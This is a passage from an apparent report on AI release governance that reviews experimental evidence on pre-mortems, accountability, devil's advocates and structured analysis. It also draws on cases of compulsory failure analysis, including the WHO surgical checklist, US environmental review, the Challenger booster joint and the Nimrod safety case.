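Imagining the opposite outcome may not be necessary. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment by Hirt and Markman in which thinking about any other outcome helped about as much. A team that expects the coding agent to succeed could also benefit from imagining an unexpected kind of success, such as hospitals adopting it in large numbers. According to the review, there is little evidence on whether the technique improves doctors' reasoning. Medical students who used a structured way of presenting cases considered more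 possible diagnoses, but it is still unknown whether they reached the right one more often.

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Arguing against one's first belief was the most common thinking strategy in the training they examined. In one experiment, it corrected managers' tendency to stay too close to an initial number when rating employees. This partly supports the idea behind the pre-mortem, though most of the tasks had a known right answer, unlike a release decision.

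### When people have to list too many reasons

Asking people for many reasons against a plan, instead of a few, may backfire. The evidence comes from *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), a study of hindsight bias, which Sanna (2004) describes as people's belief, once they know an outcome, that they "knew all along". Participants read about a historical conflict, learned how it had ended, and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found the task hard and came away thinking that the actual outcome had been more inevitable.

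They seem to have treated the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as evidence that things couldn't have gone differently. In a second experiment, everyone listed the same number of alternatives, but some people tensed the muscles used for frowning, which makes a task feel harder. Their hindsight bias also increased. Roese (2004) likewise concludes that difficulty in thinking of alternatives can strengthen the bias.

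These experiments were about past events, so the effect on a future launch is less certain. If the effect carries over, a form with twenty compulsory rows could be worse than one with three. An engineer who fills in four rows easily and then struggles for an hour might conclude that the product is safe, when she has only run out of ideas. Klein's format partly avoids this problem, since a group of ten people can produce thirty reasons without anyone having to think of more than a few.

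If people judge a failure to be likely because they can easily picture it, as the same research suggests, a vivid pre-mortem may seem to go well but raise their estimate of the risk without giving them any new information. This is one way the exercise could fail to meet the condition in Good's theorem that people change their minds only because they have learned something.

### People overlook what is missing from a fault tree

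Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list of failures is incomplete. They showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a branch for everything else. Participants estimated how often each branch would contain the cause.

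Other participants saw a version with three branches missing. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the total that people with the full tree had assigned to those branches, but it rose by much less.

| Missing branches | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it did receive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
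| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% to the catch-all branch. Those who saw a shortened tree allowed somewhat more for other causes, but they spread most of the missing probability over the branches they were shown. Experienced garage mechanics made the same kind of mistake, so knowing the subject was not enough to prevent it.

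Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued that the participants may have been less careless than this suggests. The branches are vague, and someone who doesn't see one for the ignition may reasonably count a faulty ignition under the starting system. That could explain part of the result, but the explanation works poorly for a dead battery if the tree has no battery branch.

A neat diagram can hide gaps that matter to a release decision. An executive who sees a fault tree for the coding agent without a branch for wrong server labels will probably underestimate that risk, even if the tree lists "other causes". Estimates can also depend on how the analyst draws the tree. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made people judge its causes to be more important. An analyst could therefore make hidden instructions seem more dangerous by giving emails and files separate branches,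 without learning anything new about either.

One precaution is to ask people to list possible failures before showing them anyone else's list. At Savannah River, people first write silently, and the more systematic review comes afterwards. The later reviews added 112 risks, so starting without a list also leaves gaps.

### What people do after the exercise

The clearest evidence that a pre-mortem can improve performance comes from an outdoor challenge course. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 cadets from a US military training programme worked in small teams on six unfamiliar tasks. Each team used a quick pre-mortem for half of the tasks and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. A later analysis with 52 cadets found the same pattern.

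Because each team tried both methods, differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. The cadets also carried out their own plans, so the researchers could count real mistakes. But the cadets did this within minutes and immediately saw whether the plans worked. A company's executives may wait months to learn whether a launch decision was right, and someone else has usually done the analysis.

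Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, found no such improvement in a much larger sample of 2,345 people across three studies and a pilot. In the two biggest studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs and 708 made predictions about fantasy football, and their pay depended on how well they did. Another 615 set themselves a health goal, and 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Participants imagined doing badly, imagined doing well, thought about the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise, though no single study used all four conditions.

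People who had imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success. They could then try to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction, but they were no more likely to do so than the other participants. If this holds for release decisions, an executive might become more worried about a launch and still not change the plan.

The participants' explanations may show why. Those who did a pre-mortem more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. In the sports studies, these explanations may have been partly accurate, since nobody at home can control a basketball game. The health study is stronger evidence of bias, because people have more influence over their own habits.

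An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it wrote "determined attackers found a way round the filter" instead of "we knew the filter failed on mislabelled servers and launched anyway". Both may be true, but only the second suggests an obvious fix. A facilitator could ask for at least one cause that the team itself could have prevented. Working in a team may also help, because the engineer who built the filter can't blame outsiders as easily when the person who tested it is in the room. Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals, so their results don't show whether it does.

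Much of the recent work has tested language models. In *SIMMER* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.4 to check for possible failures before it wrote a plan. Across 100 tasks, this cut the average number of failures per plan by about 1.5. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, or 0.18 from a starting average of 0.55. A model doesn't have to worry about annoying a boss or losing a bonus, so the gain presumably came from directing its attention to the right problems. That makes models useful for drafting lists of failures, but the result is little evidence of whether an executive would act on one. Among recent studies with people, *Tackling upcoming projects* examines an exercise in which a team discusses the outcome it wants and what might get in the way. The exercise doesn't require anyone to assume that the plan has failed, so the study can't show whether that assumption helps.

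### From students to executives

None of these experiments measured the decision that matters most here, whether to go ahead. The students in the flu experiment did not decide whether to adopt the plan, and Gallop's engineers could recommend changes but had no budget or launch date to defend. Fasolo and colleagues found a similar gap in research on bias generally, where only two of the 100 experiments they reviewed studied decisions by groups. Of the 32 that tried to change how people think, only five took place outside a laboratory or online survey.

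The longer lists would probably carry over to companies. Experienced engineers identified better risks in Gallop's experiment, and the Savannah River teams kept identifying them for years. The benefit could be larger in a company, because an employee who criticises the boss's launch may risk a promotion, while a student who criticises a hypothetical flu plan risks nothing. If the pre-mortem works mainly by making criticism acceptable, experiments with students will underestimate its benefit.

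Changes in confidence are less likely to change decisions, since a higher risk estimate matters only if it crosses the threshold for holding the release. Executives also have more reason than students to explain a warning away, especially if they have already promised the product to investors. Participants in the paid prediction studies risked only their own money, whereas much of the harm from a bad AI release would fall on other people.

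Making the exercise compulsory might also change how people behave in it. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran pre-mortems on American national security plans quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. They worried about leaks, and about participants who might use the exercise to weaken or delay a strategy. Miller reports that in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts, the reviewers and the sponsors always learned something new from the pre-mortem. This is testimony from people who like the method, but they have plenty of experience with it. A law that required a written pre-mortem would remove the privacy they relied on. Employees who expect a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer to read their answers may leave out the most useful ones.

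A company could allow for this by keeping the first discussion private and recording only the risks and the changes it decides to make. It could also make some decisions easier to get right without relying on anyone's state of mind, for example by cancelling a launch automatically unless a named person confirms that someone will answer alerts at night. Psychologists call such changes choice architecture. Fasolo and colleagues found no experiment that directly compared choice architecture with attempts to improve people's thinking, so nobody knows which would work better for a launch.

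Frontier developers could test pre-mortems on smaller features and updates, which they release more often than major models. They could choose at random which launches get a pre-mortem and which get only the usual review. The main measure should be whether the launch's date, audience or safeguards changed, rather than how many risks the team listed. If the usual review changes 20% of launches and the pre-mortem raises this to 40%, a trial with about 80 launches in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference.

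## Experiments on required justification and assigned criticism

When a rule makes failure analysis compulsory, the people who write the analysis have to justify it to somebody, such as a safety board or a regulator. The rule may also require a critic to argue against them. Psychologists have studied both arrangements for decades, mostly in the laboratory. Both can make people more thoughtful or more defensive, often depending on details that rule-makers could control.

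### Answering to an audience

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's views or decisions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It helps under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, must not know what the audience thinks, and must expect the audience to judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. Otherwise they tend to say what the audience wants to hear or, if they have already decided, to defend their decision. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* adds that people must believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

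Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the timing and audience conditions on 325 people. Participants gave their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some knew their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on each issue, and others marked their position first. Raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side and 3 meant seeing two sides without connecting them.

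| Audience | Complexity when thoughts came before the position | Complexity when thoughts came after the position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to answer to the stranger with unknown views made people think in more complex ways before they took a position and in simpler ways afterwards. Without an audience, it made little difference whether they had already taken a position. People apparently became defensive because they had both committed themselves and expected to justify their position. A developer that sets a launch date and then makes its staff justify the launch could therefore get worse thinking than if it had required no justification.

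Everyone who expected a conversation learned about it before taking a position, so early notice was not enough unless they also did their thinking before taking that position. A developer can't meet this condition if it announces the requirement in January, promises customers the product in May, and collects the document in June.

When people knew their audience's politics and wrote down their thoughts first, they reported views closer to that audience's. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal audience 5.49 and those expecting a conservative audience 4.37. A safety team that reports to an executive who plainly wants to launch is in a similar position. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them,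 too, to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of what was most accurate.

Even the best group in the 1989 experiment averaged only 2.05, which is below the score for seeing two sides of an issue. Complex thinking can also be wrong, and political opinions can't be scored for accuracy. But Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accountability made people less overconfident when they predicted how others would behave, which is closer to a release team's task. They also describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A sceptical board may therefore make executives less willing to admit that a launch was a mistake.

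### Judging the reasoning or the result

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare people who must justify how they decided with people who must answer for results. Those who had to justify their reasoning were less likely to keep investing in a failing choice and made more accurate probability estimates. One explanation is that pressure to get results causes stress without providing guidance on how to get them.

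The review also explains why companies may not see these benefits. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually do know, because the company gives them a template or a list of best practices. They can follow either without thinking much, and if the launch goes badly, they can say they followed the procedure. This becomes more likely as regulators specify failure analyses more precisely.

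In a much longer experiment, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to be accountable for accuracy, reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters could predict the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The accuracy group's advantage over the reasoning group grew over time, but the reasoning group shared knowledge that was more useful to other forecasters. The group accountable for both made more accurate forecasts than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

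These forecasters learned from dozens of results within a year, but a frontier developer releases few major models, and the harms that matter most are rare. If a careless team's launches each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the team would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten launches without one. Judging that team by its record would mostly reward luck. A company could instead judge predictions about rare disasters by their reasoning and score predictions about common events by their accuracy, such as how many of the coding agent's customers will mislabel a live server in the first month.

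### Role-played and sincere critics

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The term now covers anyone assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they think of it.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that compared this role-playing with sincere dissent. In the first, which began in 1998, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person for pain and suffering. The researchers had written all the messages that participants received. Every participant began by favouring less than $150,000. In some groups, one of the other members seemed to argue for much more. The arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion, while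 others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

The second experiment used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose views were unknown, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more solutions. Even the advocate known to agree with the script did not have this effect, despite making the same arguments as the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with role-players in the same way because they can't change a role-player's mind.

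Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before running these experiments. The experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether anyone made a better decision. They mainly show that a devil's advocate does less good than a sincere dissenter, but a company that can't find a sincere dissenter needs to know whether a devil's advocate is better than nobody. However, using the same script for everyone may have hidden part of the benefit of sincere dissent. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, another book extract, argues that assigned critics have little to gain from pressing their case and often give up too easily. It recommends giving experts with different knowledge separate roles instead.

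Assigned critics have improved some kinds of work. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan. The devil's advocate groups took longer but produced better assumptions. This is encouraging for failure analysis because one wrong assumption, such as that the coding agent's safeguards fail independently, can undermine the whole case for release. However, the experiment compared two kinds of critic rather than testing a critic against none. In another experiment, groups of three repeatedly chose how to allocate money, and a devil's advocate made them less likely to persist with a failing choice when the members had started with different preferences.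 Assigned critics may work best by bringing existing disagreement into the discussion.

Nemeth also describes an investment firm that has a demanding substitute for a real dissenter. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, after its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then face questions about it. This need not contradict the finding that people become defensive after they commit, because Tetlock's participants expected to defend their own position, whereas the firm's staff have to defend the opposite one. The firm's experience is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a late analysis may still be useful if the people writing it have to attack the plan.

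Sincere critics don't always change the decision either. The Church abolished its devil's advocate in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that the argument led to closer scrutiny of the evidence anyway, since dissent can improve people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, a company that requires a written dissent, such as OpenAI's dissent report, should not judge the practice only by how often the dissenter changes the decision.

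### A structured method for intelligence analysts

British and American government handbooks teach intelligence analysts a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they favour.

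*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method, known as ACH, on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and used it on a puzzle. The others worked on the same puzzle however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but the evidence made a different tribe the most likely answer.

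| | Used ACH | Used own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each item distinguished between tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

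The trained analysts' work looked more thorough, but they were hardly more likely to be right. A random guess would have been right 25% of the time. ACH has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with, and most of the people who used it ignored that information. More than a third reached a conclusion that their own table did not support. The 100% figure for the other group covers only the 16 analysts whose working the researchers could check.

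With so few analysts, the true difference in accuracy could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Many also departed from the method, and only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each explanation, as they had been taught. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it, which is probably the more useful test for an employer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the same analysts' probability estimates and found that those from the ACH group were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Dhami and colleagues cite a slightly more encouraging earlier study of 24 people, in which ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with some.

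Real intelligence problems can involve ambiguous or false evidence, and Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method that didn't help with the puzzle's tidy evidence would do better there. An AI developer's failure analysis could go wrong in the same way. If a template has rows for every component of the coding agent but no place to record how often similar launches have caused serious incidents, the team may leave out one of the most useful facts it has. Reviewers should also check that the recommendation follows from the table, because a completed table is weak evidence of how the team reached its conclusion.

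### Confidence that builds during a decision

People can become overconfident just by working through a decision. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, studied 68 entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States. Each considered a fictional business opportunity, either a laundry additive for sportswear or a furniture coating made from corn. After an introduction, they read four pieces of information, one at a time. The researchers had tested and rewritten these so that none favoured accepting or rejecting the opportunity.

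The entrepreneurs' average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though neutral information should not make anyone more confident. They tended to read each new item as support for the option they already preferred. More confident entrepreneurs slanted the information more, and more slanting went with larger gains in confidence, which the researchers describe as a cycle. Entrepreneurs who rejected the opportunity did much the same, so a safety team leaning against a launch could also read too much into an ambiguous test.

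The opportunities were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded 31 people, including 12 who were completely certain after reading only the introduction. But the slant is well established. Earlier studies measured it at about 15% of the possible maximum in doctors and auditors and 31% in mock jurors, compared with 35% in this study.

This cycle begins as soon as one option takes the lead, which can be long before anyone formally decides. In an AI company, release is probably the leading option from the day the company starts building a product. By the time of the launch meeting, executives may have spent months reading mixed test results as good news. An analysis due the week before the meeting would satisfy a rule requiring one "before the decision", but the people reading it would already be confident. Confidence also affects when people stop looking for information, so these readers may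 end the analysis early.

Warning people about the bias is unlikely to help, because they don't notice it. When the researchers asked entrepreneurs in the Korean samples how biased they had been, the answers had no relation to how much they had slanted the information. Boyle and colleagues recommend four other remedies, each with some experimental support. Decision-makers can look at all the information at once, so that no option gets an early lead; decide what each piece of information is worth before using it to choose; argue against their own emerging preference; or decide with someone who prefers another option. In one experiment, groups of four business students showed no significant slant in how they read new information as long as each option still had at least one supporter.

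### Designing a requirement around these results

For the coding agent, these results favour starting the analysis before the company sets a launch date or promises the product to customers. If the team also decides then which findings would stop the launch, such as a filter that misses more than 5% of destructive commands, it will find it harder to explain away a miss rate of 8%. People tend to defend a plan they chose, which is another reason, besides the optimizer's curse, for a new team to analyse the plan again later. If nobody else is available, the original team could at least write the case against its own plan, as the investment firm's staff do.

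The audience is harder to arrange, because everyone in a company usually knows what the chief executive wants. One solution would be to draw a reviewer at random from a pool of outside engineers and name the reviewer only after the team has submitted its analysis. The team would then have to prepare for objections from anyone. A permanent regulator would lose this advantage over time as companies learned which answers it accepted, though it could keep some of it by changing its questions for each launch.

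To find a critic, the company could privately ask employees whether they think the launch is a mistake and invite one who does to write the dissent. If nobody thinks so, it could look outside for someone with real objections. An assigned critic is a reasonable fallback, mainly for checking assumptions. A sincere critic on the staff risks more than an assigned one, so the executive in charge of the launch should have no say over that person's pay or promotion.

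Reviewers could then judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and later score the team's predictions about common events. They should not reward a team for recommending either release or delay, because authors who know which answer the reviewers prefer are likely to supply it. Nobody has tested all of these features together, and some of them conflict. For example, an outside reviewer whose views the team can't guess may also know too little about the agent to notice that the analysis omits a failure, while the engineers who know the agent best have usually spent months working towards the launch.

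## What happened when other fields made failure analysis compulsory

Surgeons, US government agencies, NASA and the British military have all had to analyse possible failures before doing something dangerous. Their records are messier evidence than an experiment would provide, but they come from settings where people had real budgets, deadlines and careers to think about.

### The surgical safety checklist

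The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. A surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Most are simple checks, such as whether this is the right patient. But the surgeon must also tell the team about critical steps and expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns, so part of the checklist is a very short failure analysis.

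*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

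From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. The rule required only reporting, but hospitals were soon claiming to use a checklist in at least 98% of operations. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before and three months after the change at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

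| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario differences were small enough to be due to chance. One explanation is that the eight-hospital study overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. At one hospital in that study, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might explain the drop, but so might chance or some unrelated change.

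Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist badly. Each of the eight hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study had a local leader, support from management and information about weaknesses in its existing practice. Three of the eight changed where staff gave antibiotics, and the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83% across the whole study. Ontario required no formal team training, and each hospital reported its own compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

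Poor use is probably only part of the explanation, though. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than late adopters.

The effect could also be real but small. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed drop was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months after adoption than would have died at the old rate. That would easily justify a few minutes' conversation, though it is far smaller than the halving in the earlier study.

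In a commentary published by Longwoods, some of the checklist's promoters in Toronto objected that the Ontario study's methods were poor and that publishing it might harm patients. They had a stake in the checklist, having helped introduce it across Canada. Haugen and colleagues provided better support for their side in 2015, with a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably works when it changes what a team does, but a rule that counts completed checklists can't guarantee that change.

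### Worst-case analysis in US environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. It requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take or approve a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw these reviews, added a rule for agencies that lacked important information and could not reasonably get it. They had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was.

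Courts enforced the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, where an oil port was planned.

Critics complained that an agency could always imagine something worse, and in 1986 the council withdrew the rule. The new rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. This was a reasonable way to limit speculation, but it also made unfamiliar dangers easier to leave out, because there is little evidence about dangers that nobody has studied.

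The Supreme Court decided how much the law required in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. A lower court ruled that the agency had to provide a worst-case analysis and a full plan to limit the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law required neither, because it set only the procedure the agency had to follow. The Forest Service could therefore have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided it had properly examined that harm first.

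A court can therefore stop a project until the agency completes its analysis, but it can't use this law to stop the project because of the findings, however bad they are. Opponents still have some power, because a lawsuit can delay construction for years, and an agency may change a project to avoid one. The law also improves some projects that never get a full statement, because an agency can avoid writing one by adding enough protections to make the project's effects insignificant.

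Researchers have found this kind of influence, though it is hard to measure. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, found that environmental specialists inside an agency had more influence when outside groups could sue the agency. The council's 1997 review of the law's first 25 years found that the process had made agencies consider environmental harm and listen to the public. But it also found that some agencies treated the document as an end in itself or tried mainly to make it "litigation-proof". Consultation sometimes began after the agency had effectively made its decision.

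By at least one account, environmental review changed a major decision. James Watkins, energy secretary under George H. W. Bush, credited it with giving his department time to resist pressure to choose the wrong technology for producing tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons. This is one official's recollection, but he had little reason to praise a process that slowed his own department.

The law became weaker in 2025. The council withdrew its government-wide regulations, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures under the act. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what a review should cover. Agencies must still write the statements, but opponents are now less likely to persuade a court that one is inadequate. The specialists will probably lose some of their influence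 if Taylor was right about where it came from.

### The space shuttle's critical items list

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift NASA's space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each one in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at every joint to keep burning gas from escaping. NASA required a failure mode and effects analysis of the shuttle's components. It classified a part as "Criticality 1" if that part's failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and such a part could fly only with a waiver. Parts with a working backup went into another category, 1R.

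Engineers found the weakness in a 1977 test, when pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. NASA still listed the joint as Criticality 1R in 1980, even though the same entry noted that the second O-ring might not seal if the first failed after pressure had built up. After further tests, NASA moved the joint to Criticality 1 in December 1982. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the new entry gave the effect of a failure as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

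The Presidential Commission found that the shuttle programme manager approved this change after a telephone call with Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, without convening the board that controlled programme requirements. NASA granted the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers believed that the second O-ring would work in all but rare cases, but this belief did not appear in the list or the waiver. The official who signed the waiver later recalled that people in the programme considered the booster one of their smallest worries.

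Engineers also had to justify keeping each critical item. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these justifications tended to defend the existing design. The justification for the joint cited successful tests and flights, along with 1,076 joints on the older Titan rocket. It left out important differences between the two rockets, a failure in a pressure test, and the damaged O-ring engineers found after the second shuttle flight.

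Nobody updated the justification as more damage appeared. Engineers found O-ring problems in these joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after that. The Presidential Commission reported that much of the paperwork continued to list the joint as 1R, and that one tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

In July 1985, after gas had burned past one O-ring and damaged the second in a different booster joint, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop launches until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to believe it would not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, and NASA's senior managers apparently never learned that it existed.

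Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, an unusually cold morning, after a booster joint leaked. All seven people on board died. The 1982 analysis had not considered how cold affects the joint's rubber O-rings, but in 1985 tests, an O-ring at 50°F failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. The estimated joint temperature at launch was 31°F. Thiokol and NASA discussed the launch by teleconference the night before, and nobody invited a safety representative.

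The analysis was incomplete, but NASA could have followed its own rule without knowing about the cold. The list already showed that the joint had no reliable backup and that its failure would kill the crew. The waiver let managers accept both facts and keep flying.

Waivers had become routine elsewhere too. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two launch criteria per launch, and recommended making most of the criteria impossible to waive. It also warned that treating all critical items alike would distract managers from the most likely failures. Ranking the items might not have helped with this joint, because managers already thought the booster was fairly safe.

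### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

British nuclear engineers had used safety cases since 1965, and regulations introduced in September 2002 made them compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The process took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of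 deviance*.

The safety case listed the danger that killed the crew as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards listed, 40% were still open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the scale of this unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

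Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent in-flight refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the military had been using its ageing Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning.

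The organisation that supported the aircraft was also under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and senior people paid less attention to safety. An honest assessment of H73 might have led to expensive repairs or grounded aircraft, so the ministry had little financial reason to seek one.

The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is persuasive, even though such conclusions are easy to reach in hindsight, because the analysts had already listed the danger and only had to finish assessing it.

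Haddon-Cave wanted the military to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that were written in-house and easy to understand. He argued in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the existing system had produced "paper safety" and that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave said in a public statement, and agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority. But it rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The new authority was probably the more important reform, because shortening a document doesn't improve safety unless someone with the power to reject it reads it.

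### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

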